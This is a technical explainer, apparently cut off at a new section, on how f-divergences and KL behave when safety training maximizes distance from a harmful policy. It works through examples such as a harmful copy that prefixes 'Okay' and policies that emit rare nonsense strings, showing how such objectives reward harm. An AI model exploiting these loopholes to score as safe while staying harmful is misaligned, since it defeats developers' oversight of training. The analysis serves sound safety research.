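# Saturating divergences and the trivial satisfaction of distance-based safety objectives

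## What is a distance between distributions, and how do safety objectives use one?

A statistical distance, or divergence, is a number that measures how much two probability distributions differ. An AI system that chooses its outputs partly at random has a probability distribution over possible outputs. A developer can therefore train the system to behave like a trusted one by making the distance between their distributions small, or unlike a harmful one by making it large. Some distances have a maximum, so how well an objective that makes the distance large works depends on what a system has to do to reach that maximum.

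### Policies, support and occupancy

A policy is a system's probability distribution over outputs or actions in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the output is the whole response. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes language models this way in analyzing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training a model on people's preferences between responses. The model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A developer can therefore draw samples from a policy and compute how likely it was to produce any given text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both capabilities in its definition of a policy.

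The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, points out that the probability a language model gives to a token is usually above zero, yet the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Two language models can therefore have the same support and still never produce the same response in any number of samples that anyone could draw.

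A robot or a game-playing agent makes many choices in a row, and its early choices decide which situations it meets later. Researchers often compare such agents by their occupancy measures, that is, by how often each policy visits each pair of state and action over a whole run. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the occupancy measure of a policy π as

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

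where s is a state, a an action and t the number of steps since the start. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less: at γ = 0.9, a visit at step 10 has weight 0.35. These values sum to 1/(1 − γ), so Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, multiply by 1 − γ to get a proper probability distribution. An occupancy measure fixes the policy behind it, except in states that the agent never reaches.

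### The measures, on one example

Suppose a system can only refuse or comply with a dangerous request. Its trained policy, P, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Another policy, Q, does each with probability 0.5, so Q = (0.5, 0.5). *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to measure how far apart two distributions like these are, and shows that the speed at which one distribution approaches another can depend strongly on the measure chosen.

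Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Here the event is a refusal, and TV = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With more outputs, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. TV also determines how well someone can guess whether a single response came from P or Q when both are equally likely. The error formula in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) implies that the best guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.7 here.

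The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence starts from ratios. A refusal is 1.8 times as likely under P as under Q, and compliance is 0.2 times as likely. KL(P‖Q) is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by P:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368.

In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. This is larger because Q puts half its weight on complying, which is five times less likely under P. Machine-learning papers call the divergence reverse KL when the trained policy comes first and forward KL when it comes second. The KL divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under the second.

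KL has a practical advantage for language models. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so a training program can compute the divergence token by token as the model generates text.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each distribution with their equal mixture M, here (0.7, 0.3), and averages the two KL divergences. KL(P‖M) is 0.116 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.087, so JS is 0.102. Neither term can be infinite, because M gives positive probability to everything that either policy can do. Corander and colleagues give log 2, about 0.693, as the upper bound. Ho and Ermon add the two terms where others average them, which doubles every value, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

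The squared Hellinger distance sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and comes to 0.211. Gibbs and Su use a form that ranges from 0 to 2, while some texts halve it.

The chi-squared divergence divides each squared difference by the probability under the second distribution and adds the results, which gives here 0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.64. It grows much faster than KL when the ratio between the two probabilities is large. With Q as the first distribution, lowering P's compliance rate to one in a hundred raises KL(Q‖P) from 0.511 to 1.61, about threefold, and χ²(Q‖P) from 1.78 to 24.3, nearly fourteenfold. TV rises only from 0.4 to 0.49.

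All the measures so far belong to one family, the f-divergences. To build one, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio P/Q at each output, and average under Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) · f(P(y)/Q(y)).

The condition f(1) = 0 makes the divergence zero when the two distributions are identical, and convexity keeps it from falling below zero. In the example, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, each with weight one half under Q. The table lists f(x) for each measure, where x is the ratio.

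| Measure | Formula | f(x) | Range | Value for P = (0.9, 0.1), Q = (0.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV(P, Q) | ½ Σ ∣P − Q∣ | ½ ∣x − 1∣ | 0 to 1 | 0.400 |
| KL(P‖Q) | Σ P log(P/Q) | x log x | 0 to ∞ | 0.368 |
| KL(Q‖P) | Σ Q log(Q/P) | −log x | 0 to ∞ | 0.511 |
| JS(P, Q) | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | ½ [x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2)] | 0 to log 2 | 0.102 |
| Squared Hellinger | Σ (√P − √Q)² | (√x − 1)² | 0 to 2 | 0.211 |
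| χ²(P‖Q) | Σ (P − Q)²/Q | (x − 1)² | 0 to ∞ | 0.640 |
| Wasserstein | least average cost of turning P into Q | none | 0 to the largest cost | 0.400 if the change costs 1 |

Different divergences have no common scale. For the same pair of policies, JS gives 0.102 and chi-squared gives 0.640, so a reported "divergence of 0.1" means little unless the reader knows which divergence was used.

Unlike an f-divergence, the Wasserstein distance requires a stated distance between each pair of outputs. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.4 of the probability has to move from refusing to complying, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between those two outputs. If all different outputs are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals TV. Suppose there is a third possible output, the same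 refusal in different words. A designer could set the distance between the two refusals at 0.1 and the distance from either refusal to compliance at 10. An f-divergence cannot use this information, since its formula contains only the probabilities.

### Imitation, avoidance and regularisation

Imitation learning tries to keep the distance between an agent's policy and a good one small. Ho and Ermon's method trains an agent to minimise the JS divergence between its occupancy measure and an expert's, with an optional bonus for randomness. It estimates the divergence using a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The loss of the best possible discriminator gives the JS divergence up to a constant.

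Some recent objectives for language models use reverse KL for the same purpose. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), a student model writes responses, and training minimises the reverse KL from the student's next-token distribution to that of a teacher model that works from written safety rules. The stated aim is to keep the student from giving probability to behaviour that breaks the rules, even though it may miss some of the teacher's good answers. Reverse KL also has uses other than safety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes training one model on a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences to several specialist models in order to merge their skills.

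Avoidance means making the distance from a bad policy or bad data large. It suits developers who have few good examples to copy but know what they do not want. Hoang and colleagues give the examples of inappropriate content in chat logs, traffic violations in driving data and treatments that ended badly for patients. Their method takes a set of undesirable demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set. It maximises a statistical distance between the agent's occupancy measure and that of the policy behind the bad demonstrations, together with an entropy term. They also describe the method as looking for a reward function that is low on the bad demonstrations and high on other behaviour, which is a broad category, and for a policy that earns that reward. Some methods of unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model, similarly push the model's outputs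 away from those data.

Regularisation charges for distance while the system pursues a reward. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the policy π to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π0),

where the reference policy π0 is usually the same model before this stage of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the second term: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The coefficient β sets the price of leaving the reference. Suppose that Q, the coin flip, is the reference, and that the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. Staying at Q earns 0.5. Moving to P raises the average reward to 0.9 and incurs a charge of 0.368β. At β = 0.5 the move pays, with a net score of 0.716. At β = 2 the net score is 0.164, and the system does better to stay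 where it is.

Safety training uses this form too. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety using example cases, maximises a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the earlier policy. Wu and colleagues study the objective with other f-divergences in place of KL, partly because a policy can still over-optimise under the KL penalty, meaning its reward-model score rises while its real performance gets worse.

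A small distance from a trusted policy can limit the probability of harm. The TV distance between two policies is the most that the probability of any event, including a harmful one, can differ between them. If the reference policy does harm in one run out of a thousand, a policy within a TV distance of 0.01 does harm in at most eleven runs out of a thousand.

A large distance from a bad policy is harder to interpret. Suppose the policy to avoid is the coin flip, which complies with a dangerous request half the time. If we swap the two probabilities in P, the trained system complies nine times out of ten, but every value in the table stays the same. An objective that rewards distance from the coin flip would therefore give the same score to a system that usually refuses and one that usually complies, so a good score wouldn't be evidence that the system is safe.

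## Can a policy be as far as possible from a harmful one and still be harmful?

A policy that differs from a harmful one by only one extra word can reach the maximum TV distance and JS divergence from it while doing exactly as much harm.

### The harmful copy

Let B be a policy that gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. For simplicity, suppose B has only one harmful answer and one refusal, each always worded the same way. Let C be a copy of B that adds the word "Okay" to the start of each response, and suppose B never starts a response with that word. C gives the same dangerous instructions as B, just as often. Let R be a policy that always gives B's refusal.

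| Output | B | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Okay" + harmful answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Okay" + refusal | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The TV distance between B and C is ½(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 1, the maximum. The TV distance between B and R is ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9.

For JS, start with the equal mixture of B and C. B and C have no output in common, so each output is exactly twice as likely under the policy that produces it as under the mixture. Both KL terms are therefore log 2, and JS is log 2 = 0.693, again the maximum. The mixture M of B and R gives the harmful answer probability 0.45 and the refusal 0.55. So

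KL(R‖M) = log(1/0.55) = 0.598,

KL(B‖M) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.55) = 0.453,

and JS is their average, 0.526.

A training run that maximises either measure would therefore rank C, the harmful copy, above R, the policy that always refuses. TV measures only how easily two policies can be told apart, as in the guessing game from the previous section. Someone who has to tell C from B by a single answer can look at the first word and be right every time. With R and B, even the best guesser is right only 95% of the time, because B sometimes refuses too.

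R scores lower only because it refuses in the same words as B. A policy that always says "Okay" and then refuses has a TV of 1 and a JS of 0.693, so safe policies can also reach the top score. But harmful policies can reach the same score, so the distance gives no reason to choose a safe policy over a harmful one.

Other terms in the objective may then determine which policy is optimal, and they can favour a harmful one. Suppose a developer maximises the average reward plus λ · TV(P, B), where λ is a positive weight, and the reward model gives 1 for complying with a request and 0 for refusing. A policy that says "Okay" and then refuses scores λ, while C scores 0.9 + λ. The highest-scoring policy says "Okay" and then complies every time, for a score of 1 + λ, so the optimum is more harmful than B, the policy the objective was supposed to avoid.

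The result depends on an answer having many possible wordings. If B's two outputs were the only ones possible, a policy with harm probability h would have a TV of |0.9 − h| from B, and the farthest policy would always refuse. Even then, the objective works only because B is harmful more than half the time. If B complied with three requests in ten, a policy that always complies would be 0.7 away from it, while one that always refuses would be only 0.3 away.

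### The range of values theorem

C's score is an instance of a general result about f-divergences. The range of values theorem, which Österreicher (2002), in *Csiszár's f-Divergences*, credits to a 1972 paper by Igor Vajda, gives a ceiling for every one of them:

D_f(P‖Q) ≤ f(0) + f'(∞).

f(0) is the limit of f(t) as the ratio t = P/Q falls to zero, and f'(∞) is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows to infinity, which is the slope f approaches for large t. If the sum f(0) + f'(∞) is positive and finite, the divergence equals it exactly when P and Q have disjoint supports, meaning that no output has positive probability under both.

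*On Divergences and Informations in Statistics and Information Theory* (Vajda and Liese, 2006) proves the basic properties of f-divergences using a generalised Taylor expansion. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, in full generality, that uses little more than convexity.

Take first the outputs that are less likely under P than under Q, so that the ratio x = P/Q lies between 0 and 1. A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. The line from (0, f(0)) to (1, 0) has height (1 − x)f(0), so f(x) ≤ (1 − x)f(0). Multiplying by Q gives

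Q · f(P/Q) ≤ (Q − P) · f(0).

Now take the outputs that are more likely under P. The line from (1, 0) to the point (x, f(x)) gets steeper as x grows, and its slope never exceeds f'(∞). So f(x) ≤ (x − 1)f'(∞), and multiplying by Q gives

Q · f(P/Q) ≤ (P − Q) · f'(∞).

For an output that Q never produces, the ratio is infinite, and by convention the term is P · f'(∞). This is the limit of the ordinary term as Q shrinks to zero, so the bound holds there too.

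It remains to add everything up. Both distributions sum to 1, so what P loses on the first group of outputs it gains on the second, and both amounts equal the TV. Therefore

D_f(P‖Q) ≤ TV(P, Q) · [f(0) + f'(∞)].

Since TV is at most 1, the theorem follows. If the ceiling is positive and finite, a policy can reach it only if TV is 1, which requires disjoint supports. Conversely, if the supports are disjoint, everything Q produces has ratio 0 and contributes f(0) in total, while everything P produces contributes f'(∞).

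| Measure | f(0) | f'(∞) | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV(P, Q) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| JS(P, Q) | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| KL(Q‖P) | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| χ²(P‖Q) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

Some texts list other values. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) omits the factor of one half from both TV and JS, so their maxima are 2 and 2 log 2. The split between f(0) and f'(∞) is also partly conventional, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves value from one column to the other without changing any divergence.

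With the functions used here, the two columns show how much each kind of change adds to the objective when Q is the harmful policy B. Each unit of B's probability on outputs the trained policy never produces adds f(0), and each unit of the trained policy's own probability on outputs B never produces adds f'(∞). C gets both amounts in full. R drops the harmful answer, which adds 0.9 × 0.347 = 0.312 under JS. It produces nothing new, so the only other amount, 0.214, comes from refusing ten times as often as B.

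The theorem also rules out fixing the problem by swapping one bounded f-divergence for another, because TV, JS and squared Hellinger all reach their maxima on exactly the same policies. A divergence with an infinite entry in the table has no ceiling, but it doesn't necessarily put R ahead of C. For example, KL(P‖B) is infinite for the copy and only log 10, about 2.3, for the policy that always refuses.

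The objective is also flat at its maximum. Among policies that begin every answer with "Okay", the probability of harm can be anything from 0 to 1 while TV stays at 1. Once a system begins every answer this way, reducing its probability of harm from 90% to zero doesn't raise its score. The theorem identifies the policies that maximize the objective. Which of them training produces depends on the initial policy, the optimization method and what else the training rewards.

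### Why the meaning of an output never enters

The formula for an f-divergence contains only probabilities, so applying the same one-to-one renaming of outputs to both policies reorders the terms of the sum without changing its value.

This applies to C. Suppose a harmless policy S answers every dangerous request with a soup recipe (probability 0.9) or a weather report (probability 0.1), neither of which B ever writes. Swapping "Okay" plus the harmful answer with the recipe, and "Okay" plus the refusal with the weather report, turns C into S and leaves B unchanged. Every f-divergence from B, bounded or unbounded, is therefore the same for C as for S.

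Butucea and colleagues prove this invariance for very general output spaces. For continuous quantities, *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) derives it by a change of variables. A smooth invertible map multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The property is well enough known that f-divergences are called "invariant divergences" in information geometry, as *On the Kullback-Leibler divergence between location-scale densities* (2019) notes.

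Statisticians usually want a divergence to ignore how outcomes are labelled, because the difference between two populations shouldn't depend on whether someone recorded their heights in inches or centimetres. Ignoring labels becomes a defect when it matters which output is which, as it does when one text is a recipe for soup and another is a recipe for a nerve agent.

*Joint Range of f-divergences* (Harremoës and Vajda, 2010) makes the same point slightly differently, by proving that an f-divergence depends only on how the ratio P/Q is distributed when outputs come from Q. If Q is B, then the ratio for C is 0 on everything B writes. The ratio is also 0 for S, for silence (if B always writes something), and for a policy far worse than B that uses different words, so all four get the same score.

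Choosing a different f can't change this, and a theorem that Imre Csiszár proved in 1974 leaves little room for a different kind of measure. In Österreicher's account, the theorem shows that f-divergences are exactly the measures with three properties. Permuting the outcomes leaves the measure unchanged. Grouping outcomes together never raises it, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio of the two probabilities is the same throughout each group. Mixing two pairs of distributions in the same proportions gives a divergence between the mixtures that is at most the corresponding average of the two original divergences. A designer who wants the measure to reflect meaning must therefore give up at least one of these properties, most naturally the first, as a Wasserstein distance does when it assigns a small distance to adding a word.

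### Why closeness gives a guarantee and distance does not

The second of Csiszár's properties is a form of the data-processing inequality. Informally, the inequality means that processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart (Luccioli, 2025, *Information theory in Lean*). Processing here means applying any rule that turns an output into something else, such as deleting its first word or giving it a label.

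If we delete a leading "Okay" from every answer, C becomes identical to B, and the distance falls from its maximum to zero. Butucea and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure. Let X be a random positive number and let Y = −X. The two never take the same value, so every bounded f-divergence between them is at its maximum. Taking absolute values removes the minus sign, just as the deletion removes "Okay", and leaves two identical distributions.

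To get a statement about safety, let the processing rule be a perfect judge that labels each output "harmful" or "harmless". After labelling, a policy P is just a harm probability, h(P), and the inequality becomes the limit on harm from the previous section:

|h(P) − h(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

No one has to build this judge, because the inequality holds for any definition of harm that depends only on the situation and the output, even one that nobody has managed to write down.

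When Q is a trusted policy, a small TV therefore limits the harm P can do. The other f-divergences also limit it, because they satisfy the data-processing inequality too. If the trusted policy does harm in one run in a thousand and the JS between it and P is at most 0.001, then P does harm in at most about six runs in a thousand.

When Q is the harmful policy B, the inequality becomes |h(P) − 0.9| ≤ TV(P, B), which weakens as the TV grows. At a TV of 1, it allows every harm probability from 0 to 1. A better proof wouldn't fix this, because at every distance from 0 to 1 there is a policy exactly as harmful as B. For any δ in that range, a policy that behaves like C with probability δ and like B the rest of the time has a TV of exactly δ from B and a harm probability of 0.9.

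Distance from B is still necessary for safety. A policy that does harm at most 1% of the time must have a TV of at least 0.89 from B, because the inequality implies that the harm probability can fall by at most the TV. A developer can therefore reject a policy within 0.1 of B without further testing, since it does harm at least 80% of the time. A large distance shows only that a policy meets a necessary condition, which C also meets.

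TV also obeys the triangle inequality. Since R has a TV of 0.9 from B, any policy within 0.01 of R must be at least 0.89 from B. But being that far from B does not imply being close to R, because the policies at least 0.89 from B include C and most others.

Objectives that keep a system close to a trusted policy also don't account for meaning, but the mistake is less dangerous in their case. If R is the trusted policy, a policy that says "Okay" and always refuses is just as safe as R but at the maximum distance from it. The objective therefore penalizes a harmless change of wording. This wastes training effort and may prevent some useful changes, but it doesn't cause a harmful policy to be accepted as safe.

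The guarantee from closeness is only as good as the trusted policy, and it covers only situations in which the distance is small. Even there, it only limits how much the probability of harm can increase. A TV of 0.01 allows one additional catastrophe in every hundred runs, which would be far too many for some systems.

### Do real models ever reach the maximum?

One might object that the theorem concerns a case which never arises for language models. The last step of such a model is normally a softmax, a function that turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that are all above zero. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore never reach the maximum exactly, so in principle there is always something left for training to improve. (Many systems discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, which brings exact zeros back, but set that aside.)

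The objection is correct about the exact maximum, but the copy can be farther from B than the policy that always refuses without reaching that maximum. Suppose C now starts 99.9% of its answers with "Okay" and B starts 0.1% of its answers that way. If we label each answer only by whether it starts with "Okay", the data-processing inequality implies that the distances between the full policies are at least as large as those between the label distributions. So TV is at least 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, and JS is at least 0.685. The policy that always refuses still has a TV of 0.9 and a JS of 0.526.

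The habit could be weaker. If B practically never starts with "Okay", and C otherwise behaves like B, then C is farther from B than R is once it starts more than nine in ten answers with the word. At exactly nine in ten, its TV is 0.9 and its JS is 0.526, the same as R's. Two policies can differ in more places in longer answers, so a single word is a conservative example.

The inequality from the proof of the range theorem also helps in interpreting a score just below the maximum. Dragomir (2004) presents it as a refinement of the theorem in *A General Divergence Measure for Monotonic Functions and Applications in Information Theory*, and Binette (2019) shows in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* that it is the best possible bound at each value of TV. Dividing a bounded divergence by its maximum therefore gives a lower bound on TV. For example, a JS of 0.685 implies a TV of at least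 0.988, so the two policies hardly ever produce the same output. Österreicher distinguishes between using f-divergences near zero to measure similarity and using the gap that remains near the maximum to measure "orthogonality", his term for having no outcomes in common. An avoidance objective that is doing well operates near the maximum, where only the overlap is left to measure.

The softmax always leaves some room for improvement, but here that room is very small. With a JS of 0.685, the system can gain at most another 0.008, nearly all of it by saying "Okay" even more reliably.

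## Does an unbounded divergence such as KL avoid the problem?

The harmful copy C gets the top score under TV and JS. Maximising an unbounded divergence such as KL instead removes the top score, but a policy can then earn a high score through a change that hardly affects what it does.

### Infinite scores for small changes

A tiny change can make KL infinite, because KL is infinite whenever its second distribution gives zero probability to something the first can produce. KL(π‖B) is therefore infinite if π writes, even once in a billion answers, something that B never writes, and KL(B‖π) is infinite if π never writes something that B sometimes does. Suppose B ends one answer in a thousand with "Cheers", and π matches B except that it never does this. Then KL(B‖π) is infinite, while TV is only 0.001.

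*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes both effects in imitation learning, where they penalize a policy for leaving out something the expert does and for doing something the expert would almost never do. An avoidance objective turns these penalties into rewards. Under KL(B‖π), a policy that always refuses gets an infinite score because it never gives the harmful answer, and a policy that always complies gets the same score because it never refuses.

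### The rare string

For language models, whose probabilities are rarely exactly zero, these infinities become large finite numbers. Suppose B writes a certain string of nonsense with probability 10⁻¹². Let G be a policy that behaves like B in nine answers out of ten and writes the nonsense string in the tenth. For R, which always refuses, and for G,

KL(R‖B) = log(1/0.1) = 2.30,

KL(G‖B) = 0.1 log(0.1/10⁻¹²) + 0.9 log 0.9 = 2.44.

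G therefore ranks above R under KL, although G still gives the harmful answer 81% of the time and has a TV of only 0.1 from B. With a rarer string, a policy could rank above R by writing nonsense even less often. If B gave the string a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, the policy would need to write it in just over 0.5% of its answers.

Chi-squared is much worse, giving R a score of 9 and G a score of about ten billion. A policy that writes the nonsense in only four answers per million scores 16, which also beats R. The last row of the table adds the copy C, assuming that B starts one answer in 10¹² with "Okay" and then continues as usual.

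| Policy | Harmful answers | TV | JS | KL(π‖B) | χ²(π‖B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuses (R) | 0% | 0.9 | 0.526 | 2.30 | 9 |
| Nonsense in one answer in ten (G) | 81% | 0.1 | 0.036 | 2.44 | 10¹⁰ |
| Nonsense in four answers per million | 90% | 0.000004 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 16 |
| "Okay" before every answer (C) | 90% | 1 | 0.693 | 27.6 | 10¹² |

TV and JS put R well above both nonsense policies, while KL and chi-squared put R and G in the wrong order. All four divergences put C above R, but KL and chi-squared do so by a much wider margin.

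G has the largest divergence possible for its TV and range of ratios. Binette gives the maximum of an f-divergence when the TV is δ and the ratio π/B runs from m to M. For chi-squared, this maximum is δ(M − m). G's ratio is 0.9 on everything B normally writes and 10¹¹ on the nonsense, so the maximum is 10¹⁰, which equals G's chi-squared divergence. The corresponding maximum for KL is 2.44. If M is unlimited, both divergences can be arbitrarily large at any TV above zero.

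An unbounded divergence such as KL can be high because of a difference that rarely appears, whereas a bounded one is high only when the difference is complete, though that difference may be meaningless.

### No point at which to stop

Training would continue past G, because writing the nonsense more often raises the score further. KL(π‖B) is strictly convex in π, so a mixture of two different policies always scores below the better of them. The best policy therefore always gives the same output, the one that B is least likely to write. If responses have no length limit, there is no least likely string and the score can grow without bound.

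A model that writes only gibberish is harmless but useless, so a developer would add a reward for good answers. Suppose refusing earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the objective adds 0.1 · KL(π‖B). Always refusing scores 1.23, while always writing the nonsense string scores 2.76. If 0.1 · TV replaces the KL term, the scores become 1.09 and 0.1. The TV term can never add more than 0.1, so it cannot outweigh the reward of 1 for refusing.

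Shrinking the weight on KL doesn't help much. Suppose responses can run to 1,000 tokens and B gives each token of its least likely response a probability of one in a million. The KL from B can then reach about 13,800. To keep the gibberish from scoring highest, the developer needs a weight below about 0.00007. At that weight, a model that always refuses gets a bonus of only 0.00016 from the KL term, which is too small to steer the model away from B.

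KL(B‖π) has the same defect. A policy that refuses except for one harmful answer in 10¹² scores 24.5. If training lowers that probability to 10⁻²⁴, the score roughly doubles to 49.4, although no user could notice the difference. Each further training step also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, which is one reason unlearning by gradient ascent on unwanted text can badly damage a model.

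### What a bound is good for

A bound also limits how much damage a single outlier can do. Ke and colleagues list the function a discriminator must learn to estimate each divergence. For TV, this function takes only the values ½ and −½ wherever the two probabilities differ, so an outlier counts no more than an ordinary sample. For KL, it is one plus the log-ratio, which is unbounded.

Ratios between small probabilities are also sensitive to small numerical differences. *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), a documentation page for verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, compares a training program and a text-generation program running the same 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights. Numerical differences between the programs made the probability ratio highly volatile for unlikely tokens, while TV was more stable. For example,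 if one program gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it three in a million, the ratio is 3, but the token adds only 0.000001 to the TV.

Some training methods cannot use an unbounded penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to prove theorems by matching it to a target distribution that gives wrong proofs zero probability. Under reverse KL, the reward for a wrong proof would therefore be minus infinity. The paper instead uses alpha-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. For α below 1, the reward for a wrong proof is −1/(1 − α), or −2 at α = ½. The method still has to clip the reward from above, because at low α a correct proof that the model rarely writes can produce an enormous ratio of target to model probability and a very noisy reward.

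### Clipping and sampling put a ceiling back

Clipping is a common way of keeping KL manageable. Suppose a program counts any log-ratio above 10 as 10. G's score falls from 2.44 to 0.91, below R's 2.30, so clipping fixes the rare-string example. But it also makes the objective bounded, with a maximum score of 10. A policy reaches that maximum if everything it writes is at least 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under B. The harmful copy C meets this condition, so it gets the maximum score.

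The source code of verl contains a clip of this sort. One of its KL estimators, k3, computes r − 1 − log r for each token, where r is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained one. The code limits log r to between −20 and 20, then caps the result at 10. A token reaches that cap when it is about 14 times as likely under the reference as under the trained policy, or about 60,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. Past the cap, the term has no gradient. The code is meant to keep a model close to its reference. If someone reversed the sign to push the model away, they would be maximising a quantity that saturates at each token, although the total for a response could still grow with its length.

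Even without clipping, a program has to estimate KL, because the exact value for two language models is a sum over infinitely many strings. The usual method samples responses from the trained model and averages their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but can be negative, which true KL never is. The k3 estimate is never negative, but it can vary much more from sample to sample. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared the two on a small model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Plain averaging gave a KL of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large deviation came from occasional negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but very unlikely under the tuned one, so r was huge. Computing the next-token KL exactly at each position,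 and sampling only the text that leads up to it, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

A good estimate of KL can also have the wrong gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out that differentiating the plain log-ratio as a loss term gives an expected gradient of zero. The KL value in the training log is correct on average, but the term doesn't push the model in any consistent direction. In their experiments, this made training unstable at several settings.

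All these methods assume that the program can compute probabilities under both policies. A developer who wants to avoid bad behaviour often has only a set of bad examples, and the number of examples then limits how large a KL anyone can establish. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method valid for all distributions can use N samples of B to guarantee with high confidence that KL(π‖B) is above log N, even when π is known completely.

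The proof replaces B with a slightly different policy,

B′ = (1 − 1/N) · B + (1/N) · π.

B′ gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that π gives it, so the ratio π/B′ never exceeds N and KL(π‖B′) is at most log N. But with probability at least one quarter, N samples from B′ include none from the π part, and then they are distributed exactly like N samples from B. A method that often returned a value above log N on samples from B would therefore often do so on samples from B′, where that value would be too high.

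With 10,000 bad examples, the limit is 9.2. Certifying the copy's score of 27.6 would take about 10¹² examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same log N limit when both distributions are known only from samples. This limit especially affects avoidance objectives, because the developer wants to know that the policy is at least a certain distance from B.

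This happens because outputs too rare to appear in the data can dominate KL. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which P is a fair coin and Q gives heads with probability either 1/2000 or e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In 100 tosses of Q, heads will most likely never appear in either case, so the data look the same, but KL(P‖Q) is 3.1 in the first case and 499 in the second. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) derives how many samples are needed to estimate a divergence when the ratio P/Q has a known limit. The number of samples from Q must grow in proportion to that limit for KL, and at least in proportion to its cube for chi-squared, but it doesn't depend on the limit for the Hellinger distance, which is bounded.

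McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits guarantees, and an estimate without a guarantee can still be useful. But the common estimators are also unreliable when the KL is large. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) studies methods that train a neural network to estimate the ratio from samples. For one widely used estimator, the variance with n samples is at least (e^KL − 1)/n, even if the network has learned the true ratio. At a KL of 10 and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least about 4.7. Another estimator has much lower variance but can never return more than log n. Song and Ermon propose clipping the ratios in part of the calculation, which lowers the variance but adds bias.

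Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, find that estimating the ratio with a classifier tends to fail once the KL exceeds about 20. At that point a classifier can separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio badly. In their test case, an exponential increase in data reduced the error only linearly. They can estimate ratios at larger KLs by building a chain of intermediate distributions, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplying the results. A single classifier gives much the same result for a KL of 30 as for a KL of 300, because JS saturates once the samples can be separated almost perfectly.

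## How far apart are ordinary language models to begin with?

Most pairs of chat models from different companies are already close to the maximum TV distance, even though nobody trains them to differ. The evidence comes from classifiers that predict which model wrote a text.

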